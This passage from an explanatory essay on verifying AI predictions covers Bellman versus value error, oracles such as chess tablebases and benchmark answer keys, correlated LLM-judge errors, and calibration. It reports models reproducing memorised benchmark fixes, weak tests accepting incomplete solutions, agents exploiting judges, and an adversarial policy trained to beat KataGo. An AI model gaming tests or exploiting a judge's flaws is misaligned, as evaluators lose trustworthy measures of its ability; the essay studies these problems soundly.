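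Their other argument applies even when no step is missing. Errors in the same direction largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. With a discount of 0.99, predictions that are all too high by 1 have a Bellman error of only 0.01. If each prediction is too high or too low by 1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 1. When the average size of the Bellman error is 1, the predictions can be off by anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 on average.

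The value error in a state equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the discount-weighted average of the Bellman errors over the states that follow, so Bellman errors with opposite signs can offset one another, while those with the same sign accumulate. Squaring the Bellman errors or taking their absolute values discards the signs, which makes it impossible to distinguish these two cases.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots whose movements involve no randomness, so the TD error and the Bellman error were identical. They estimated the true values by running the robots. One training method, Bellman residual minimisation, directly reduces the Bellman error on recorded steps. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the next prediction fixed for a while and moves only the present prediction towards the resulting target. The table shows the results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running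 robot, and gives the value error as a fraction of the average true value. More noise means the recorded behaviour was less like the behaviour whose value the methods had to predict.

| Noise in the recorded behaviour | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
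| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

At the highest noise level, residual minimisation had a Bellman error 1,600 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error was twice as large. Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate on every noisy dataset for all five robots. Residual minimisation can reduce the Bellman error by moving the next prediction towards the present one, which doesn't necessarily make either more accurate.

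Missing data can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers trained and tested on one complete run of 1,000 steps and added a third method, which learns directly from the returns that followed. For HalfCheetah, residual minimisation had an average Bellman error of 0.41 but a value error of 23.39, while learning from returns had errors of 2.76 and 2.75 respectively. For two of the five robots, however, learning from returns did best on both measures.

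The Bellman error also tracked accuracy more closely in narrower comparisons. Among predictors produced by residual minimisation, its correlation with the value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 across the five robots when the test data came from the behaviour under evaluation. On slightly noisy test data, the correlation was negative for every robot, between −0.46 and −0.83. So a lower Bellman error can be good evidence of accuracy among similar predictors tested on data from the behaviour under evaluation, but it is a bad way to choose between predictors in general.

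Later writers have accepted the finding. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) calls it well known, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) includes an example in which the Bellman error is zero but the value error is large.

### Identical data, different errors

Randomness adds another difficulty, because true predictions often change from one step to the next as the agent learns more. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates this with three states. From A, the agent goes to B or C with equal probability and no reward. It then receives a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C, and the run ends. Without discounting, the true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

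| | A | B | C | Average squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Smoother predictions | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

With the true values, the prediction jumps by 0.5 on leaving A and then matches the reward exactly. With the smoother predictions, the difference is 0.25 on both steps, which gives a lower average squared difference. So false predictions can be more consistent from step to step than true ones.

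The Bellman error avoids this problem by averaging the jumps from A, one up and one down, before squaring. But a single recorded step contains only one of the jumps. To estimate the squared average without bias, a checker can take two independent next steps from the same state and multiply their TD errors, which is called *double sampling*. The checker can do this in a simulator by returning to the earlier state and running the next step again, but a robot in a real corridor usually can't.

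More data would solve the problem if the agent could always recognise its state, since it could average over many visits to each state. Sutton and Barto show that when different states look the same, even unlimited data may not determine the Bellman error. Their proof compares two processes. Where the table gives two possibilities, each has a probability of one half.

| | From A | From B | From B′ |
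|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state process | To B, reward 0 | To A, reward 1; or back to B, reward −1 | (no such state) |
| Three-state process | To B or B′, reward 0 | To A, reward 1 | To B or back to B′, reward −1 |

B and B′ look identical to the agent, so it has to make the same prediction for both. In either process, it sees A with a reward of 0, then a run of apparent Bs, each with a reward of −1 except the last, which has a reward of 1. A run of one B has a probability of 1/2, a run of two has 1/4, and so on. These probabilities are the same in both processes, so the agent could not tell the processes apart however much data it saw.

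Suppose the agent predicts 0 everywhere. In the two-state process, the rewards of 1 and −1 from B average to 0, so the Bellman error is zero. In the three-state process, B is always followed by 1 and B′ always by −1, so the squared Bellman error is 1 in both B and B′. The agent spends a third of its time in each of the three states, so the average squared Bellman error is 2/3. The same predictions on the same data therefore have two different Bellman errors, depending on a structure the agent cannot see.

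The predictions that minimise the Bellman error also differ between the two processes. In the two-state process, they are 0 everywhere. In the three-state process, with a discount close to 1, they are about −0.5 for A and 0 for the apparent B, although the true value of A is 0 in both processes. Lowering the prediction for A makes the step out of A less consistent but the step from B into A more consistent, and these effects balance at about −0.5. Someone who knew the hidden structure and minimised the Bellman error would therefore replace a correct prediction for A with a false one.

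The value error isn't learnable from data either, but the predictions that minimise it are, which isn't true of the Bellman error. Suppose one process gives a reward of 0 or 2 at random from a single state, while another moves at random between two identical-looking states, one giving 0 and the other 2. Data from the two processes are indistinguishable. If the discount is 0, a prediction of 1 is exactly right in the first process and off by 1 in both states of the second, but it is the best available prediction in both processes. In general, the average squared gap between predictions and actual returns equals the squared value error plus an amount that doesn't depend on the predictions, so the predictions that best fit the returns also minimise the value error.

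*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) explains that double sampling can estimate the Bellman error without contradicting this result, because it requires the ability to reset the state, which ordinary data don't provide. Another way to estimate the Bellman error is to make assumptions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) discusses *Bellman completeness*, the assumption that for every set of predictions a learner can represent, it can also represent the right side of the Bellman equation. Under this assumption, a second fitted function can estimate how much of the squared TD error is noise.

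Researchers have also proposed weaker checks that they can estimate from data. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* averages the errors with various weights without squaring them first, so one next step per state is enough. Van der Laan (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, groups states with similar predictions and checks whether the right side of the Bellman equation matches those predictions on average. His method then adjusts the predictions to remove systematic mismatches. He notes that poor coverage of the relevant situations limits the gains. The corridor predictions of 9, 10 and 11.1 would pass his check on the recorded steps because each state has zero error, so the average error in any group is also zero.

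### Consistency as an aid to learning

Consistency can still be useful for learning. In *Commit to the Bit*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) study an agent that cannot tell the positions in a corridor apart, although their true values differ. The agent uses Q-learning, which moves the predicted value of an action towards the next reward plus the highest predicted value at the next step. Ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors. When the agent kept to one choice until its observation changed, it quickly learned the best behaviour. It had in effect learned the value of the position where it entered the corridor, which is wrong for other positions but good enough for choosing a direction. The guarantee that this method works requires the best behaviour to be the same wherever the agent enters a group of identical-looking states.

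In *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) trained an agent's values and its model, which predicts the next state and reward, to be consistent with each other. An older method called Dyna adjusts only the values to fit the model, but Farquhar and colleagues adjusted both to satisfy the Bellman equation on imagined sequences of steps. A model that predicts no reward anywhere, with values of 0 to match, satisfies this equation perfectly even if the environment does give rewards, so they also kept training the agent on real experience.

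How Farquhar and colleagues enforced consistency made a large difference. Adjusting both sides of the equation to match each other was ineffective for predicting values in small random environments, and it performed badly in Atari video games and the puzzle game Sokoban. They suspect that the agent drifted towards trivial solutions like the one with no reward, though they didn't show this directly. Treating the later side as a fixed target worked better. The agent then learned from less experience than the baseline in five of six games, and a refined version modestly improved the median score across 57 Atari games.

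Consistency also spread errors. When the researchers started the agent with an inaccurate model of the rewards, the method's benefit fell faster than Dyna's as the model became less accurate. The false rewards could distort only the values in Dyna, but with joint updates they could also distort the agent's model of what happens next, which then distorted the values further.

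## What does agreement with an oracle show?

The beliefs of the agent in the simulated building add up to 1.1, so at least one of them is wrong, but the total doesn't show which. An oracle gives a separate answer for each belief. Here the oracle is the simulator, and subtracting its probabilities from the agent's gives an error for each of the three beliefs.

| On stepping forward | Agent's belief | Oracle's answer | Error |
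|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Open floor | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Door | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The consistency check could detect only the sum of these errors, whereas the oracle also shows which beliefs need correcting and by how much.

A checker can also ask an oracle about situations that have never occurred. If the agent has turned left at every junction so far, no recording shows what lies to the right, but someone can place the agent there in the simulator and compare its predictions with the simulator's output. An oracle would also have revealed the false predictions in the corridor with no reward, because a simulator of the whole corridor would return 0 for every position.

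All this assumes that the oracle is right. Exact solutions nearly always are, but other AI models, the least reliable kind of oracle, are often wrong.

### Exact solutions

The best-known exact solutions are chess *endgame tablebases*. A tablebase lists every legal position with a given small set of pieces, along with the result if both sides play perfectly. To build one, a program starts from checkmate positions and works backwards. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules until they settle no more positions, and the rest are draws. Like the Bellman equation, the rules relate each position to the ones that can follow it. But the program covers every position, and every win or loss it records traces back to an actual checkmate, which rules out false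 values.

A tablebase gives the winner, the moves that keep the win and often how many moves it takes. Looking up an answer takes very little computation, but building the table takes a lot, and storing it takes a lot of space. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), which used six-piece tablebases to study mistakes by human players, put the size of the seven-piece ones at more than a hundred terabytes. The chess site Lichess later opened the first free seven-piece tablebase to queries and downloads, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

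Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to count the mistakes of Leela Chess Zero, the program whose ratings contradicted each other in some of the consistency tests. They took nine endgames with three or four pieces and had Leela choose a move in every position where the choice could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training, each without search and with a search of 400 simulations per move. The table shows the totals.

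| Player | Mistakes in 54,031 three-piece positions | Mistakes in 20,633,233 four-piece positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network, no search | 568 | 2,061,880 (10.0%) |
| Weak network with search | 13 | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong network, no search | 5 | 47,581 (0.23%) |
| Strong network with search | 0 | 714 (0.0035%) |

With search, the strong network made a mistake in about one in 29,000 four-piece positions. The test covered every relevant position in those endgames, so this rate has no sampling error. The test also produced a complete list of Leela's mistakes under those settings, which no consistency check could do.

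The tablebase also showed what went wrong in individual positions. In one, two king moves would have won, but Leela chose a third that only drew. The network rated the drawing move at 0.91, where 1 is a certain win, and the better of the winning moves at 0.85. Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to change its choice. In another position, the network's first choice was the winning move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with a drawing one.

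The tablebase gives the exact distance to checkmate, so Haque and colleagues could also see where mistakes clustered. In endgames with a queen against a rook, Leela with search went wrong only where the outcome depended on a long sequence of moves. Without search, it made more mistakes at distances that few positions share. The network may have met few such positions in training, but the researchers had not examined its training games. They tested Leela's moves and not its ratings of positions, and a correct move is only indirect evidence that a program has judged the position correctly.

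*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) later extended the comparison to the program Stockfish and to five-piece endgames, using a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. The tablebases also showed that, oddly, when Stockfish had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, it was more likely to make a mistake if the pawn was under attack. It failed to preserve the win in only 2,388 of 931,942 positions, but the pawn was under attack in 87% of those, compared with 57.5% of the positions it played correctly.

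Even with a perfect oracle, an agent's score depends on how it is tested. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a neural network that tries to checkmate a lone king with a king and rook. Its weights came from hand-derived rules instead of training. The network forced checkmate 61.79% of the time against one optimal defender but only 8.66% of the time against every possible defence. An optimal defender always picks a move that delays checkmate as long as possible, so the first test doesn't measure how the network handles other replies. A second version won every time, but it read the distance to checkmate straight from the solved table, so its score shows only that it contained the oracle.

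### Simulators, proof checkers and invented worlds

A checker can use a simulator to answer any question about the simulated world, including what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Some answers, such as the agent's true position, are already in the simulator's memory. Estimating a probability usually takes repeated runs. To estimate the chance of a wall, a checker could simulate the step forward from many situations that look the same to the agent and count the walls. After 10,000 runs, the estimate would usually be within 0.01 of the true value. A checker can also compare an agent's entire learned map with the real one.

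Each of these answers takes computing time, and somebody has to write the simulator first. The answers are also correct only for the simulated building. If the programmer put a door in the wrong place, an agent that agrees with the simulator will be wrong about the real building.

A proof checker tests something much narrower, whether a given argument proves a given statement. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, uses it to check AI systems' proofs for a set of 68 mathematical problems. Checking a proof in ordinary language takes experts a lot of work, whereas checking one written in Lean is automatic. Most of the work is then in translating the problem into Lean, which is also where the main risk of error lies. If the translation doesn't match what the mathematicians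 meant, a valid proof will establish the wrong statement. Fifty of the 68 translations came from an existing Google project, and AI wrote the other 18, which Epoch AI warns may contain errors. A rejected proof is also little evidence that the statement is false, since a true statement can have any number of bad proofs.

Researchers can also invent the facts first and generate the evidence from them. For *AvalancheBench*, Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications for three fictional businesses and generated matching sales records, customer reviews, advertising images and support documents. Agents received the data and 58 questions, but not the specifications, which the researchers had used to derive the answers.

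One question is whether a travel agency's polished advertisements get more clicks than natural-looking photos. They do, but the researchers wrote the rules for clicks and gave polish no direct effect. The polished pictures showed popular subjects more often. With a real company's records, nobody could be so sure of the cause. Among pictures of the same subject, the gap shrinks from 8.35% to 3.88%, and an agent must find that it shrinks to match the answer key. Since the gap doesn't disappear, the key here reflects what an agent can learn from the data, which is less than what the researchers know about the invented world.

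The best of five systems scored 0.82 out of 1, and one run of all three tasks cost $47 on average. Each answer is marked separately against the key, but Kłeczek and colleagues traced 29% of the lost points to answers that failed because the agent had reused a result from another question. An agent's errors can therefore far outnumber their causes.

### Answer keys from experts

Experts can answer questions that no program can solve or simulate, but their time is expensive and they make mistakes. In 2026, audits of three widely used benchmarks found far more faulty questions than users had assumed.

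| Benchmark | Date of audit | Problems covered | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | at least 59.4% |
| FrontierMath | June 2026 | full set of 350 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Pro | July 2026 | 731 public tasks, 286 of them in detail | 27.4% or 34.1%, depending on the reviewers |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so checking the answer key is also slow. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 were removed.

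The hardest group, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of them. If the key had the wrong answer to all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. This suggests that scores based on the faulty key were more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring how much each one knew.

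SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The model reads a description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. People wrote those tests, so they work as an answer key that a computer can apply. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve.

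In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three.

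The figure of 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected, which were ones that a model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark if all the others were sound. But this selection will mostly miss tests that accept wrong code, because problems with such tests look like successes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for detailed review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while software engineers found 249 in a separate review. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

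This time, the reviewers also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Such faults may have raised scores on the benchmark, where the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed only sound tasks could have scored at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done this with incomplete solutions, by guessing requirements that the description left out, or by remembering the original fix.

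### Correcting for the oracle's mistakes

If a checker knows how often an oracle is wrong, a simple formula can sometimes correct for it. Take a set of yes-or-no claims, and let $a$ be the agent's accuracy and $e$ the oracle's error rate. The agent and the oracle agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the share of claims on which they agree is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

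and solving for the agent's accuracy gives

$$a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the agent and the oracle agree on 86% of claims and the oracle is wrong on 5%. The agent's accuracy is then 0.81/0.90, or 0.90. Out of 1,000 claims, the agent gets 900 right, and the oracle agrees with it on 855 of those. The oracle also gives the same wrong answer as the agent on 5 of the other 100, which brings the total to 860 agreements. The agent's accuracy is higher than the 86% agreement rate because the oracle marked 45 of the agent's correct answers as wrong.

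Independence means that the oracle is no more likely to be wrong where the agent is wrong than anywhere else. Without this assumption, accuracy also depends on $b$, the share of claims on which both are wrong:

$$a = m + e - 2b$$

The agent's accuracy is the share of claims where both are right, $m - b$, plus the share where only the oracle is wrong, $e - b$. In the example, $b$ can be anything from 0 to 0.05, so the agent's accuracy can be anything from 0.91 down to 0.81. If the errors are independent, $b$ is 0.005 and the accuracy is 0.90.

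In the extreme case, the agent makes exactly the same errors as an oracle that is right on 95% of claims. Agreement is then perfect, although the agent is wrong on 5% of claims. An agent that was right about everything would score only 95%, because it would disagree with each of the oracle's mistakes.

An agent can learn an oracle's errors by seeing its answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. For some tasks, OpenAI also got every frontier model it tested to reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description. When an answer matches a mistake in the key that nobody could have worked out, the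 match is better evidence that the agent remembered the answer than that it can do the task.

The formula also requires an estimate of the oracle's error rate, and making that estimate requires a more reliable oracle for at least a sample of the questions. The 2026 audits had to use teams of engineers and mathematicians for this.

### Other models as judges

The oracle can be a separate AI model, preferably a stronger one. This is inexpensive and works for any question that someone can put into words. However, it relies on the agent and the oracle making different mistakes, and there is good evidence that they often make the same ones.

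In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice exam question when both were wrong. In one collection of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. In another collection of 349 models, most questions had ten options, and errors matched 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance.

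Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A checker who picks the strongest available judge for a strong agent may therefore be picking the one most likely to share the agent's mistakes.

These figures probably overstate how far the models share errors in reasoning. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would pick the same one more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures, because two models that both give the true answer count as making the same error when the key is wrong. This would happen more often with accurate models.

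Unanimous failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 exam questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On some, every model chose the same answer. The cause could be a shared misconception or a mistake in the answer key, and someone has to check the question to find out which.

To see the effect on judging, Kim and colleagues scored each model by how often its answers matched a judge model's. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it also gave. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Scoring by agreement produces this pattern because a judge that gets 80% of the questions right will match a perfect agent on 80% of them and an exact copy of itself on 100%.

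Asking several models and taking the majority answer doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but identifying the correct answer each time would have required an oracle.

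A judge's mistakes do even more damage when an agent trains against it, because the agent can learn to exploit them.

### Where oracles run out

Software engineers have studied the shortage of oracles for decades as the *test-oracle problem*, the difficulty of telling whether a program's output for a given input is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that researchers have developed many ways to generate test inputs automatically, but those methods don't provide the correct outputs to compare with. If nobody has written a precise specification, a person has to inspect the results.

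Barr and colleagues define two properties that an oracle should have. Let $D(a)$ mean that the oracle accepts a behaviour $a$, and $G(a)$ that the behaviour really is correct. The oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct:

$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

SWE-bench Verified was incomplete because some of its tests were too strict and rejected working code. SWE-bench Pro was also unsound because some of its tests accepted unfinished code. A test that rejects everything is sound but not complete, while one that accepts everything is complete but not sound. To measure either property, a checker needs to know the ground truth $G$, which Barr and colleagues say is impossible in all but the most trivial cases.

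Testers often have only partial oracles, which answer some questions but not others. A crash, for example, is a fault in almost any program. Testers can also run two independently written programs on the same input and investigate any difference, though they will miss mistakes that both programs share. *Metamorphic testing* is a form of consistency check that uses known relations between correct outputs. Fluri and colleagues used it when they reflected chess positions.

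They had little choice, because the tablebases available to Haque and colleagues went up to seven pieces, and even the sparse positions that Fluri and colleagues generated for their reflection test had at least eight. Leela is of most interest in crowded positions, where no exact solution exists. It plays these positions better than any human, so a grandmaster who disagrees with it is more likely to be wrong.

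An agent that is better than its checkers can sometimes still be checked. Lean can verify a proof that no mathematician could have found, because following a proof is easier than discovering one. Checking is hardest when judging an answer takes as much skill as producing it, as with an evaluation of a complicated chess position.

Mathematics written in ordinary language falls somewhere in between. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a panel that met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs by AI systems. Grading a single proof normally takes half a year or more. The panel counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

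More capable models can also help repair the oracles used to test them. OpenAI says that flaws in benchmarks have become easier to find because models can inspect problems, tests and attempted solutions in much greater depth. In the FrontierMath review, AI helped flag errors that expert vetting had missed, and people then checked the flags. Confirming a specific error is usually much easier than searching hundreds of problems for one, so people can sometimes correct an answer key with help from a model that knows more than they do.

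## What does agreement with held-out data show?

Many questions that no oracle can answer still have outcomes that can eventually be observed. Nobody can look up the true chance of rain tomorrow, but by tomorrow night it will have rained or not. A faulty sensor can record the outcome incorrectly, but the outcome itself can't be wrong in the way an expert's answer can.

The agent must not have learned from the held-out outcomes, because it could then match them from memory. Suppose an agent steps forward once from each of 1,000 marked spots in a simulated building, and each time the simulator puts a wall in front of it with a probability of 0.5. If the agent memorises the results and predicts that each will recur, its squared error on those steps is zero. When it goes round again, about half its predictions are wrong and its average squared error is about 0.5. An agent that gives every wall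 its true probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 both times, so it scores worse than the memorising agent on the first round but better on the second.

For an agent that never stops learning, each new outcome can serve as held-out data, as long as the checker scores the agent's prediction before the agent learns from that outcome. Data that developers set aside for testing can lose its value if it leaks into training, or if developers keep choosing whichever version of the agent scores best on it.

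### Why true probabilities score best

A short calculation shows why the squared error behind the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If a wall has a true probability $p$ and the agent gives it $q$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term comes from chance, and no forecast can change it. The term before it is zero only when $q = p$, so any other forecast does worse on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *strictly* proper when the true distribution is the only forecast with the best expected score. Strictness matters because a rule that gave every forecast the same score would also be proper, but useless. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in the 1970s researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology made proper scoring rules a standard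 way to assess forecasts.

The table compares the agent's belief in the running example (0.7 for a wall, 0.2 for open floor and 0.2 for a door) with the true probabilities.

| What the agent meets | True probability | Brier score of the agent's belief | Brier score of the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Open floor | 0.3 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| Door | 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
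| Average over many steps | | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The true probabilities score better by 0.05 on average, which is the squared distance between the two forecasts. But each step has an even chance of showing a wall, and when it does, the false belief scores better. So a single outcome can't refute a probability of 0.7, or any other probability except 0 and 1.

Outcomes alone also don't show how good a score of 0.67 is, because it could come from a poor forecaster of something fairly predictable or a perfect forecaster of something close to random. Comparing two forecasters on the same steps avoids this problem, because chance contributes the same expected amount to both scores.

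### How many trials it takes

Suppose the checker has 100 held-out trials from the agent's position, and the agent met a wall in 52 of them. If $f$ is the share of trials with a wall and $n$ is the number of trials, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true probability is

$$f \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

A range calculated this way contains the true probability for about 95% of samples. Here the range is 0.42 to 0.62, which excludes the agent's 0.7. If 0.7 were right, only about one in 8,500 sets of 100 trials would have 52 or fewer walls.

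With 6 walls in 10 trials, the range is roughly 0.30 to 0.90, though the formula is crude for so few trials. This range includes both 0.7 and 0.5, so the sample barely helps to choose between the agent and the simulator. Even if the true probability were exactly 0.7, an agent would meet 6 or fewer walls in 10 trials 35% of the time.

Even the larger sample doesn't establish that the probability is 0.5, since 0.45 and 0.6 also fit. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. Narrowing it to 0.01 either way would take about 9,600 trials.

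These calculations assume that the trials are independent and come from the same situation. A hundred camera frames of one step forward count as one trial. If the agent made all 100 steps on a day when somebody left a door open, the range would be just as narrow but could be too high or too low.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Many events, such as a particular election, happen only once, so nobody can test a forecast of them by repeating them. Evaluators instead group different events to which the forecaster gave the same probability. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, in each group, the share of events that happen equals that probability. For example, rain should fall on 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 0.7 probability of rain.

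A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One correctly gives rain a probability of 1 or 0 each day, while the other always gives 0.5. Both are calibrated, but their average squared errors on rain are 0 and 0.25. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) credits the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg, among others, with the point that judging a forecaster takes a second property, *refinement*. The average squared error is the sum of a term for each property:

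$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}(q_t-y_t)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_q \frac{n_q}{N}\,(q-\bar y_q)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_q \frac{n_q}{N}\,\bar y_q(1-\bar y_q)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $y_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, $n_q$ is how often the forecaster gave the probability $q$, and $\bar y_q$ is the share of those times that the event happened. Lower is better for both terms. The refinement term is zero if, for each stated probability, the event either always happened or never did.

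Suppose a building has two equally common kinds of position, and an agent that steps forward hits a wall 90% of the time from the first kind and 10% of the time from the second.

| Forecast at each kind of position | Calibration | Refinement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

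The forecaster in the third row isn't calibrated, but it scores much better than the calibrated one in the first row. The last forecaster is always wrong and scores worst, but anyone who noticed this could reverse its answers to get perfect forecasts. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) makes this point about a forecaster with reversed signs, whose forecasts are miscalibrated but still contain information.

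An agent can look perfectly calibrated even when its individual probabilities are wrong. Suppose it gives a wall a probability of 0.7 at two equally common positions where the true values are 0.5 and 0.9. Walls will appear 70% of the time, matching its prediction, although it is off by 0.2 at both positions. Detecting these errors requires separate records for each position.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that a forecaster that always states the overall frequency is calibrated, and that more refined forecasts help people make decisions that better fit what they want but are harder to calibrate. More refined forecasts are also harder to check, because they split the data into smaller groups. With 100 trials and ten different stated probabilities, each group has about ten trials, which is barely enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.9.

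### What nobody recorded

Held-out data can directly test only beliefs about what somebody observed. Data from recorded corridors can support a belief about an unrecorded one only if we also assume that the corridors are alike. Collecting more data from the same corridors doesn't test that assumption.

The Go program KataGo is a well-documented example of an agent whose knowledge failed outside the situations it learned from. In Go, two players place stones to control territory and can capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Part of its neural network predicts from the current position whether it will win.

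In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called the *adversary*, to beat KataGo. The adversary started out playing at random and trained against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own side of the games and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, that adversary lost all 1,000 games. If 1,000 independent trials contain no failures, the failure rate for trials of that kind is probably below 0.3% (the 95% confidence bound is about $3/n$ for $n$ trials). But all 1,000 games were against the same adversary, so they gave no evidence about how the repaired program would do against a new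 one. The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it won 95.7% of 1,052 games.

The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. In the games the adversary won, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes KataGo as still confident many moves after its position had become hopeless. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimates had larger errors in these games than in games against itself until about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

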